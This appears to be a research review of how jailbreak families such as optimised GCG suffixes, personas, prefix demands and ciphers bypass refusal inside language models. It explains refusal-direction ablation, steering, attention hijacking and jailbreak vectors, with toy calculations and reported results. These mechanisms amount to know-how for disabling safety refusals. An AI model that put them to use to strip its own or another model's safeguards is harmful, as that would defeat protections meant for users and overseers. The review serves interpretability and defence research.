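# How different jailbreak families bypass refusal inside language models, and whether this explains diverging robustness rankings

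## Refusal, jailbreaks and the tools for looking inside a model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Rankings of models by jailbreak resistance change with the attack. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored Google's Gemma4-31B above xAI's Grok 4 against an attack that keeps rewording the request (47 to 23, where higher is safer), but well below it against ciphers (75 to almost 100). One proposed reason is that attacks prevent refusal through different changes inside the model, called routes, and a model may resist one route but not another.

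Researchers who have looked inside language models disagree about whether jailbreaks bypass refusal in several different ways. Some think every attack weakens the same refusal signal. Others distinguish attacks that hide the harm in a request from attacks that block the refusal. Some think role-play makes the model adopt another character, and others doubt that any general explanation will hold across attacks, models and requests. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each group measured and where in the model they measured it, so this section starts with the measurements.

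### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large corpus of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, typically with example refusals and rewards for answers that human or AI raters prefer. A refusal is ordinary model output that this training has made likely after certain prompts, rather than the product of a separate filter in the network.

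The user's words reach the model inside a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The model then writes its response one token at a time. If it does not reason in writing first, its opening tokens already begin either a refusal or an answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that the choice in such a model therefore has to form at the boundary between prompt and response.

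Those opening tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. It produced harmful output for 68.6% of the requests when it answered freely, but for 2.1% when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", presumably because text that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training seems to rely on this shortcut, since the predictions of the trained and base models differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. This leaves the trained model vulnerable when its answer starts differently. When Qi and colleagues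 started its answer with a handful of harmful tokens, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still describes most safety training as concentrated on the opening tokens.

The standard account of refusal, with a single decision point just before the answer, comes from models that do not write out a chain of thought first. Reasoning models, which do, complicate this account. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four reasoning models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only a prompt, so at least part of the outcome forms during the reasoning. In one model, one opening sentence led to consistent refusal, while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost complete compliance.

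### Attack families and how to score them

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same general strategy. In role-play and persona attacks, the user asks the model to play a character or places the request in a fiction, where refusing would seem out of place. Persuasive rewording presents the same request differently, for instance as research or with an appeal to authority. PAIR automates this by having a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request. Encoding attacks put the request into a cipher, a less common language or the form of a programming task. Format and prefix demands specify how the answer must begin or rule out the phrases a refusal would need.

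GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best known optimised-suffix method, adds a string of tokens found by an automatic search to the end of the request. The search usually aims only to make an agreeable opening to the reply more probable, which is the weak spot that Qi and colleagues describe. Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with demonstrations of compliance, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that their success grows with the number of demonstrations. Multi-turn attacks approach the goal over several messages that each look harmless.

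There is no standard list of jailbreak families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into seven, and groups distracting instructions and overlong contexts under cognitive overload. A single attack can also belong to more than one family. The well-known persona prompt DAN ("Do Anything Now"), for example, casts the model as a character and also dictates how its answer must begin. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found that such mixing is usual in prompt injection, a related kind of attack that overrides an application's instructions, often through text planted in a document or web page. Mixing complicates studies of internal states, because a result about "persona attacks" may be partly due to the formatting demands that accompany the persona.

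The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as judged by a grader. Some graders search the reply for stock refusal phrases, while others are language models that judge whether the content is harmful. A phrase search counts an incoherent reply as a success, so *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a refusal score and a separate safety score. Across 79 models, success rates from the two kinds of grader correlated at 0.86, according to *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026). That is good agreement overall, but models close together in a ranking could still swap places depending on the grader. The score also depends partly on chance. When *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*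 (2025) compared ten answers to each prompt, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The question behind the internal studies comes from a theory about behaviour in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In the simplest case, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with certain words. The instruction looks harmless, so the model complies, and a refusal is then very unlikely to follow those words. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. A large model learns ciphers and rare languages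 in pretraining, but its safety examples may include few or none of them, so it can follow an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory by using it to design attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Attacks based on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 that they had adapted from the companies' own safety tests. To check that the attacks worked for the supposed reason, they replaced the prescribed opening with a neutral greeting, or a list of rules against refusing with its opposite. In both cases, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

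These are good reasons to take the theory seriously as an account of which prompts work. It is less secure as an account of why they work, since Wei and colleagues saw only the models' inputs and outputs. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for these failures remain insufficiently understood. Still, the theory naturally suggests a prediction that Wei and colleagues did not make. If a cipher succeeds through mismatched generalisation, the model's internal states should perhaps show little sign that the request is harmful. If a demand for a certain opening succeeds through competing objectives, the internal states should show that sign, but something else should have outweighed the refusal. Testing this requires a way to find "harmful" or "refuse" among the numbers inside a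 model.

### Finding a direction

Researchers looking inside a model usually examine the residual stream, the vector that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) carries for each token. This vector is a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model, and it starts as a fixed code for the token. Every layer then adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Because layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, later layers can still use what an early layer added unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

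Most of this research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such vectors. The standard way to find one is the difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the vector x at a chosen layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. Every combination of layer and token gives its own r, so they kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in a validation set while changing little else.

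As a toy example, suppose each vector has only two numbers. Two harmful requests give the vectors (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). The length of r is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing r by 5 gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

The projection of a vector onto r̂ is how far the vector extends in that direction, which we calculate by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The harmful average has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and the harmless average has 2.8. If a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak produces the vector (5, 1), its projection is 3.8, close to the harmless average. But its first coordinate is still the same as the harmful average's, and we can't tell this from the projection alone.

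Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the vector's own length, so it measures angle and ignores length. For (5, 1) it is about 0.75. The vector (10, 2) points the same way and is twice as long, so its cosine similarity is also about 0.75, but its projection is 7.6, which looks clearly harmful. Studies differ in which measure they report. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses cosines, while *EmoRSS* (2026) uses projections, scaled by how much they vary over ordinary requests.

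The papers also differ in what they contrast, which is a more serious difference. The requests a model refuses are mostly the harmful ones, so a direction computed from ordinary examples could represent harm, refusal or a blend of the two. Arditi and colleagues computed what they call a refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same name for a direction that contrasts requests the model refused with requests it did not, and *EmoRSS* uses it for a direction taken from a classifier trained to tell refusal from compliance.

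### Reading a state and changing it

Such a classifier is called a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a property from the internal states. If a probe can tell harmful from harmless requests, the states contain that information in a form the probe can use, but the model itself may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists several ways that probe results can mislead. The probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany the property, later layers may ignore the property, and a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions, so accuracy cannot identify the direction that the model relies on.

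*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies capitulation, in which a model flips its answer, and reports the effect of removing the matching direction from each of three models. Removing the directions with quality scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change behaviour, although the 0.632 direction was statistically significant. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a significant correlation can come with no causal effect.

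To test for causes, researchers change the model's internal state during a run and watch what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream. In the toy case, adding r to the harmless average (2, 2) gives (5, 6), the harmful average. If a real model refuses harmless requests after this change, adding the direction is enough to produce refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) explains that adding too small a multiple may do nothing, while too large a multiple can move the state so far from normal that the output is nonsense.

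A direction can also detect a property well but steer the model's behavior poorly. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an example in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A monitor that read the model's representation of harm caught every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. Under the same attack, adding the harm direction to the model's states restored refusal of harmful requests to 71–83% at the best settings, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless ones.

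Ablation removes a direction. The formula subtracts from each vector its own projection:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Ablation sends both toy averages, (5, 6) and (2, 2), to the same point, (0.32, −0.24), because they differ only along r, the direction it removes. If refusal disappears when researchers ablate a direction throughout the model, refusal depended on something along that direction. Arditi and colleagues found such directions in 13 open models, and their experiment is central to the single-signal view.

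Ablating this direction is one way to stop refusal, but a jailbreak might stop it in another way, so the ablation result doesn't show that jailbreaks suppress the same direction. Similarly, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) treats steering and ablation as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, without also claiming that the direction causally mediates it.

Activation patching comes closer to showing what an attack changed, because it compares two specific runs. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with two prompts about landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save an internal state from the Paris run, insert it at the same place in a run on the Colosseum prompt, and check whether the answer moves towards "Paris". For jailbreaks, the natural pair is a plain request that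 the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. If placing a state from the refused run into the jailbroken run brings refusal back, that state was sufficient to restore it. If placing a state from the jailbroken run into the refused run breaks refusal, the original state was necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. If two components can each produce refusal independently, damaging either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tries only that experiment will wrongly conclude that neither matters. If refusal needs both components, restoring either one alone does not bring it back. Every result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

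Jailbreaks add a difficulty because a jailbroken prompt is often far longer than the original, and its tokens have no obvious counterparts in it. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip token states in the original request until the lengths match. They admit the scheme is arbitrary, though other schemes they tried gave similar results.

All these methods except patching require someone to choose in advance which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network trained to approximate an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features by looking at the texts that activate them, which can reveal components of refusal that nobody thought to test for. However, the reconstruction is only approximate, and researchers must intervene on a feature to learn whether it affects the model's output. *Decodability is Not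 Causality* (2026) used features to analyze a probe for truthful and deceptive answers. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe. Many of the probe's features therefore had little effect on what the model wrote.

### Which token to read

A prompt has hundreds of tokens, each with its own residual stream, but studies of refusal concentrate on the last instruction token and the post-instruction tokens. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's request. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this is the earliest position at which the model can have processed the whole request. The post-instruction tokens are the part of the chat template that closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's. They are the same for every prompt,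 so any difference in their states between prompts must come from what the model has computed about the preceding text. At the last of these tokens, the model predicts the first token of its answer.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made the case for reading a model's representations separately at the last instruction token and the last template token. In a LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers recount that when they deleted the post-instruction tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, although the request itself was intact. This suggested that refusal forms, at least in some cases, on the template tokens. They then looked at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because only in these cases does refusal not match harmfulness. The model's representations of the harmful requests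 it had answered were closer to those of other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but closer to those of harmless requests it had also answered at the last template token.

Chua and colleagues follow this practice. They use the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the post-instruction position, so the two calculations differ only in the token used. Harmfulness and refusal may not always divide so neatly between these positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that template tokens inserted partway through an answer separate harmful content from harmless more clearly than the answer's own tokens do, so template tokens carry information about harm too. The exact position also varies between models, even within one study. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the last token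 of the prompt in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B.

All of this requires access to a model's internal states, and companies that offer a model only through an interface let outsiders see only its text. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and mostly from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues built their theory on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, whose internal states outsiders cannot examine. The same is true of Grok 4. Rankings nevertheless list open and closed models together. Deniz and colleagues also tested models as deployed, with the providers' content filters switched on, so a closed model's good score may reflect a filter outside the model.

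## The view that attacks share one mechanism: a weakened refusal signal

The simplest explanation of jailbreaks is that a safety-trained model has one internal signal for refusal, and every successful attack weakens it. A role-play prompt and a string of nonsense tokens would then have the same effect inside the model, however different they look. This explanation is right only if a single signal controls refusal and attacks from different families weaken that signal rather than get around it.

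### Removing and adding one direction

Arditi and colleagues provide the evidence that one signal can control refusal. They studied 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), some aligned by fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. In each model, they found a refusal direction and ablated it at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before the ablation, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead.

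In the reverse experiment, the researchers added the direction at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Because the stated reason was danger, the direction may represent something closer to danger than to refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues accept this possibility and use the term "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does.

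The evidence suggests that ablation doesn't stop refusal simply by damaging the model. When the researchers built the ablation permanently into the weights, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores fell consistently only on a test of truthfulness, by 1 to 3.5 points, and many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse.

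However, removing the direction did not work equally well in every case. With its weights edited this way, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests from the HarmBench test set, about the same as with GCG suffixes optimised for each request (79.5%). Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the conversation, but to only 22.6% with it. The system prompt preserved some refusal even after the direction was removed, and further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain this.

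### How an optimised suffix weakens the signal

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak also weakens the refusal direction, using one optimised suffix that worked against Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's state at the last token. The similarity was high for the plain requests and for those with the random suffix, but with the optimised suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

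Arditi and colleagues traced the fall in the refusal signal to attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step that each draw information from selected earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. With the optimised suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model. Arditi and colleagues also note that an earlier study found that suffixes left a model's representation of harm largely unchanged.

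Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. In 1,000 of the successful attacks, they blocked different groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix. Blocking the post-instruction tokens almost always made the attacks fail, while blocking other connections did so only occasionally.

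Most optimised suffixes do more than supply an agreeable opening to the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by writing such an opening into the answer themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the same connection still made more than 60% of attacks fail. They also ran the reverse test on 300 pairs of attacks, each pair containing a failed and a successful attack on the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the post-instruction tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

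They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last template token:

dominance = (contribution · total) / (total · total)

Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 2) and the request (0, 1), for a total of (4, 3). The suffix's dominance is (16 + 6)/25 = 0.88, and the request's is 3/25 = 0.12. In the upper half of Gemma2's layers, GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was clearest. The trend held even among attacks the model refused, so strong hijacking was not just a by-product of success.

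The researchers also used the finding to build a defence, which shrinks the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's input to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. The success rate of a set of GCG attacks fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama-3.1, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by about two points or less.

This evidence makes the explanation of suffix attacks much more secure, but it covers only one family of jailbreaks. The handwritten jailbreaks in the comparison, which press the model to begin its answer cooperatively, hijacked attention much less than GCG did. If all attacks weaken the same signal, hijacking is only how suffixes do so. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that the request's loss of influence is a more direct view of the shift away from harm-related directions that other researchers had reported, though they leave the exact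 relation to those directions for later work.

### Restoring the signal in other attacks

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, compared four kinds of attack on three models: GCG suffixes, PAIR's rewordings, human-written jailbreaks, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. For each attack, they took the requests on which it succeeded and averaged the change it made to the model's state at the last token of the user's turn. All four average changes pointed away from the refusal direction, with cosine similarities well above those for a random comparison direction.

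This shows only that the signal falls during successful attacks. To test whether the fall matters, the researchers ran the same successful prompts again but reset the refusal component to its average value for the requests without an attack:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + average of (r̂ · x) r̂ over the original requests

In the toy example from the previous section, the jailbroken request had the state (5, 1) and a projection of 3.8, while plain harmful requests had an average projection of 7.8. The reset moves the state four units along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), to (7.4, 4.2). This raises the projection to 7.8 and leaves the attack's changes at right angles to r̂ in place.

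The reset effectively disabled all four attacks, and the researchers saw no loss in the quality of the models' text. This is better evidence than ordinary steering gives. Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so a refusal after steering reveals little about how an attack worked. The reset changes the state along this direction only about as much as the attack had, so it would have done little if the attack had not changed the refusal component. The attacks therefore seem to have needed the drop in that component, at least where the average used for the reset is close to the value that the individual request would have had without the attack.

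Yu and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction ablated. If attacks work by removing the refusal signal, a model that learns to refuse without it should be harder to attack. Success rates fell for a wide range of attacks in all three models, as the shared-mechanism view predicts.

### Jailbreak vectors that transfer between families

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) makes the broadest case for a common mechanism. The study tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. The types included personas, fictional framings, rules about style or forbidden phrases, requests split into pieces, and GCG suffixes. Most came from the collection of Wei and colleagues, but the study left out the Base64 and ROT13 encodings and multi-turn attacks.

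The 2024 preprint of this study, which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery posted under the same title, covered 25 jailbreak types and four models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The published version adds three Llama models and one strong attack that works on them. Most of the evidence still comes from the original four, 2023-era models that many simple jailbreaks could break.

For each type of jailbreak, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector at the last instruction token in a middle layer:

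v = mean over requests of (x with the jailbreak − x without it)

Each vector records the average change that one type of attack makes to a request. Vectors were made only for attacks that worked on a given model, which left 12 to 14 types for each of the original four models.

If attacks work in the same way, their vectors should point in similar directions. The cosine similarities were all positive, and Ball and colleagues report averages between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models. In the preprint, most pairs lay between 0.4 and 0.6. If each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part that all the vectors share and a part of its own that is at right angles to all the other parts, then the cosine similarity of two vectors is the squared length of the shared part. A similarity of 0.5 would then mean that half of each vector's squared length comes from the shared part and half is particular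 to the attack.

When Ball and colleagues plotted the changes for individual requests in the preprint, the points clustered by type of jailbreak. In the Vicuna models, related types, such as the two fictional ones, also lay near each other. They then compared the jailbreak vectors with one from translating requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and another from the contrast between happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller in MPT. The similarity among jailbreak vectors was therefore not simply a result of all vectors in the model being alike.

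Similar vectors may not have similar effects, so the researchers also steered the models with them. They took 20 successful examples of each attack type, subtracted each type's jailbreak vector in turn at every token, and counted how many attacks still worked. In Qwen, every vector cut the average success rate to 1% or less. In the other three original models, most vectors cut it to less than 5%, and the least effective cut it to about 14%. Random vectors of the same length cut it only to between 57% and 71%, and some of that reduction came from garbled answers rather than refusals.

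People cannot read GCG suffixes, yet in the three models for which the researchers could build a vector from them, subtracting that vector stopped every example of every other attack type, including personas and fictional framings. The three Llama models gave similar results from far fewer examples, with 0% to 18% of attacks still succeeding after a jailbreak vector was subtracted, compared with 57% to 85% after a random one was.

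The vectors could also cause jailbreaks. In the preprint, adding one to the model's states during plain harmful requests produced harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The average change an attack makes to these states is therefore often enough to break refusal without the attack's text.

These results are strong, but the subtraction test has a weakness that the reset in Yu and colleagues mostly avoids. Subtracting a vector that points away from refusal pushes the model towards refusal, however the attack worked. An attack that bypasses refusal in some other way could therefore still fail if the push is strong enough. The push was strong in Qwen, where subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points. The transfer does show that each type of attack,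 on average, moves the model in a direction that matters for refusal, and that these directions overlap enough for subtracting one to counteract another.

### Lower perceived harm as the common cause

Ball and colleagues propose that the overlap comes from jailbreaks making the model represent the request as less harmful. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, and computed a harmfulness vector from the difference between the two versions' activations at the last instruction token. Similarity to this vector rose steeply towards the end of plain harmful requests, but was lower at that point with any of the successful jailbreaks. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT.

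The attacks that lowered perceived harm most did not succeed most often, although one might expect them to if lower perceived harm explained success. The largest drops came from two attacks that bury the request among unrelated writing tasks, and one of them worked on only about a third of requests in Vicuna 13B. A prompt called evil_confidant, which casts the model as a villain, lowered perceived harm relatively little in Qwen but succeeded on over 96% of requests.

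The proposal is hard to defend by supposing that refusal has a threshold. A threshold would explain why the size of the drop in perceived harm does not track success, since a further drop below it would change nothing. But to explain evil_confidant, the threshold would have to lie just below the normal level for harmful requests, and then it is hard to see why attacks with much larger drops fail so often. Ball and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may sometimes recognise the harm but fail to trigger refusal, or that the aim of following instructions may outweigh it. Both possibilities fit the older theory of Wei and colleagues.

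They also tested the proposal more directly by removing the harmfulness component from every jailbreak vector and repeating the transfer experiment. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks that still worked, averaged over vectors and attack types.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
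| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Removing the harmfulness component cut the vectors' advantage over a random vector by roughly 70% in the Vicuna models and Llama 2, by about half in Qwen, and hardly at all in MPT. So perceived harm accounts for much of the transfer in most of these models, but the vectors share something else that can also restore refusal. The removal also made the vectors only slightly less similar to one another, which supports this reading. However, a single vector may not have captured all of the model's representation of harm, so some of it may have remained in the vectors. Ball and colleagues conclude that lower perceived harm is central but not the only mechanism.

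The harmfulness vector may be partly a refusal direction, since adding it to harmless questions made the model refuse them. The results therefore cannot show whether the model no longer detects the harm or detects it but fails to refuse.

### Several refusal directions and one shared target

The main challenge to this view is that refusal may not be one-dimensional. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging the states of harmful and harmless requests. Their method rewards three effects: ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged.

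They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with no negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

With two basis directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains the toy refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) and countless others, and in a refusal cone each of them should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though the drop was smaller in larger models. On this account, the difference of means finds one of many usable directions.

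The directions in a cone could still all belong to a single mechanism. Even directions at right angles to each other can interact, because later layers mix what earlier layers wrote. When the researchers ablated one such direction, the other also became weaker in later layers. So they looked for pairs in which ablating either direction leaves the model's expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that came close to this and still broke refusal more often than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference-of-means direction, which suggests that they contribute separately to refusal.

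This matters for jailbreaks only if a prompt can act on one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress the first of their independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. A prompt can therefore act on a refusal direction other than the usual one. But the researchers designed these suffixes to do so, and the result doesn't show whether a role-play prompt or a GCG suffix optimised in the normal way works through a separate direction. The search also limited how different the directions could be, because it used the usual refusal direction to generate all its example refusals and harmful answers.

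Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3, a reasoning model, as well as in Qwen 2.5, which does not write out its reasoning. Researchers still use single directions where they work. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, from November 2026, extracts one per layer and checks that adding and removing it has the expected effect.

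Defenders of a common mechanism can reply that several directions may still feed one decision. The best support for this reply comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The paper took this as a sign that the directions were distinct, whereas Ball and her colleagues took similar values as a sign that jailbreaks have something in common, and both readings are fair by the earlier calculation.

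Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a claim of confusion. Sparse autoencoder features suggested a reason, since a small core of them was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were specific to a style or topic. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals that cite a lack of knowledge and those that cite a safety concern. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, and the choice of direction changed which reason the model gave.

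The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the strengths that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, leaving little room for differences between them. Ablation shows the differences more clearly. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating a direction computed from a single kind of refusal made the model comply with at most 14.1% of the harmful requests it had refused, while ablating one computed from all eleven kinds raised this to 81.1%. This suggests that the kinds of refusal share a substantial component that the narrower directions capture poorly. The pattern was less clear in Qwen-7B, where a direction computed only from wrongly refused harmless requests reached 73.5%.

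The refusals that jailbreaks have to overcome may also be simpler than refusal in general. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that variation among refusals of harmful requests was more concentrated in its leading component than variation among mistaken refusals of harmless requests, which took substantially more components to describe.

The number of dimensions a model uses to represent refusal probably depends on how developers train it to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make ablating a single direction less effective. If so, the single signal in many open models may result partly from training them to refuse in nearly the same words every time.

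## The view that attacks either hide the harm or block the refusal

The two-signal account treats failing to detect harm and failing to refuse as separate failures. Ball and colleagues could not tell the two apart. On this account, a model represents whether a request is harmful, and that representation normally triggers a second signal that produces the refusal. An attack can hide the harm, so that nothing triggers a refusal, or it can leave the harm visible and block the refusal. The older theory of Wei and colleagues suggested a similar prediction for ciphers and for demands about how an answer begins. The account holds only if harm and refusal are separate signals inside the model and attacks affect them differently.

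### Separate directions for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides the main evidence for two signals. In the clustering study described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that a model's states clustered by the request's content at the last instruction token and by the model's behaviour at the last template token. They also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token grouped both answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones by content in every model.

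Zhao and colleagues raise another explanation for the result at the template token. The model's state there could still represent harmfulness, and the model might refuse some harmless requests because it wrongly represents them as harmful. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, according to their conference slides. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary steering test could not distinguish the two directions.

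The researchers therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing produce opposite answers. They show the model a user's request, ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

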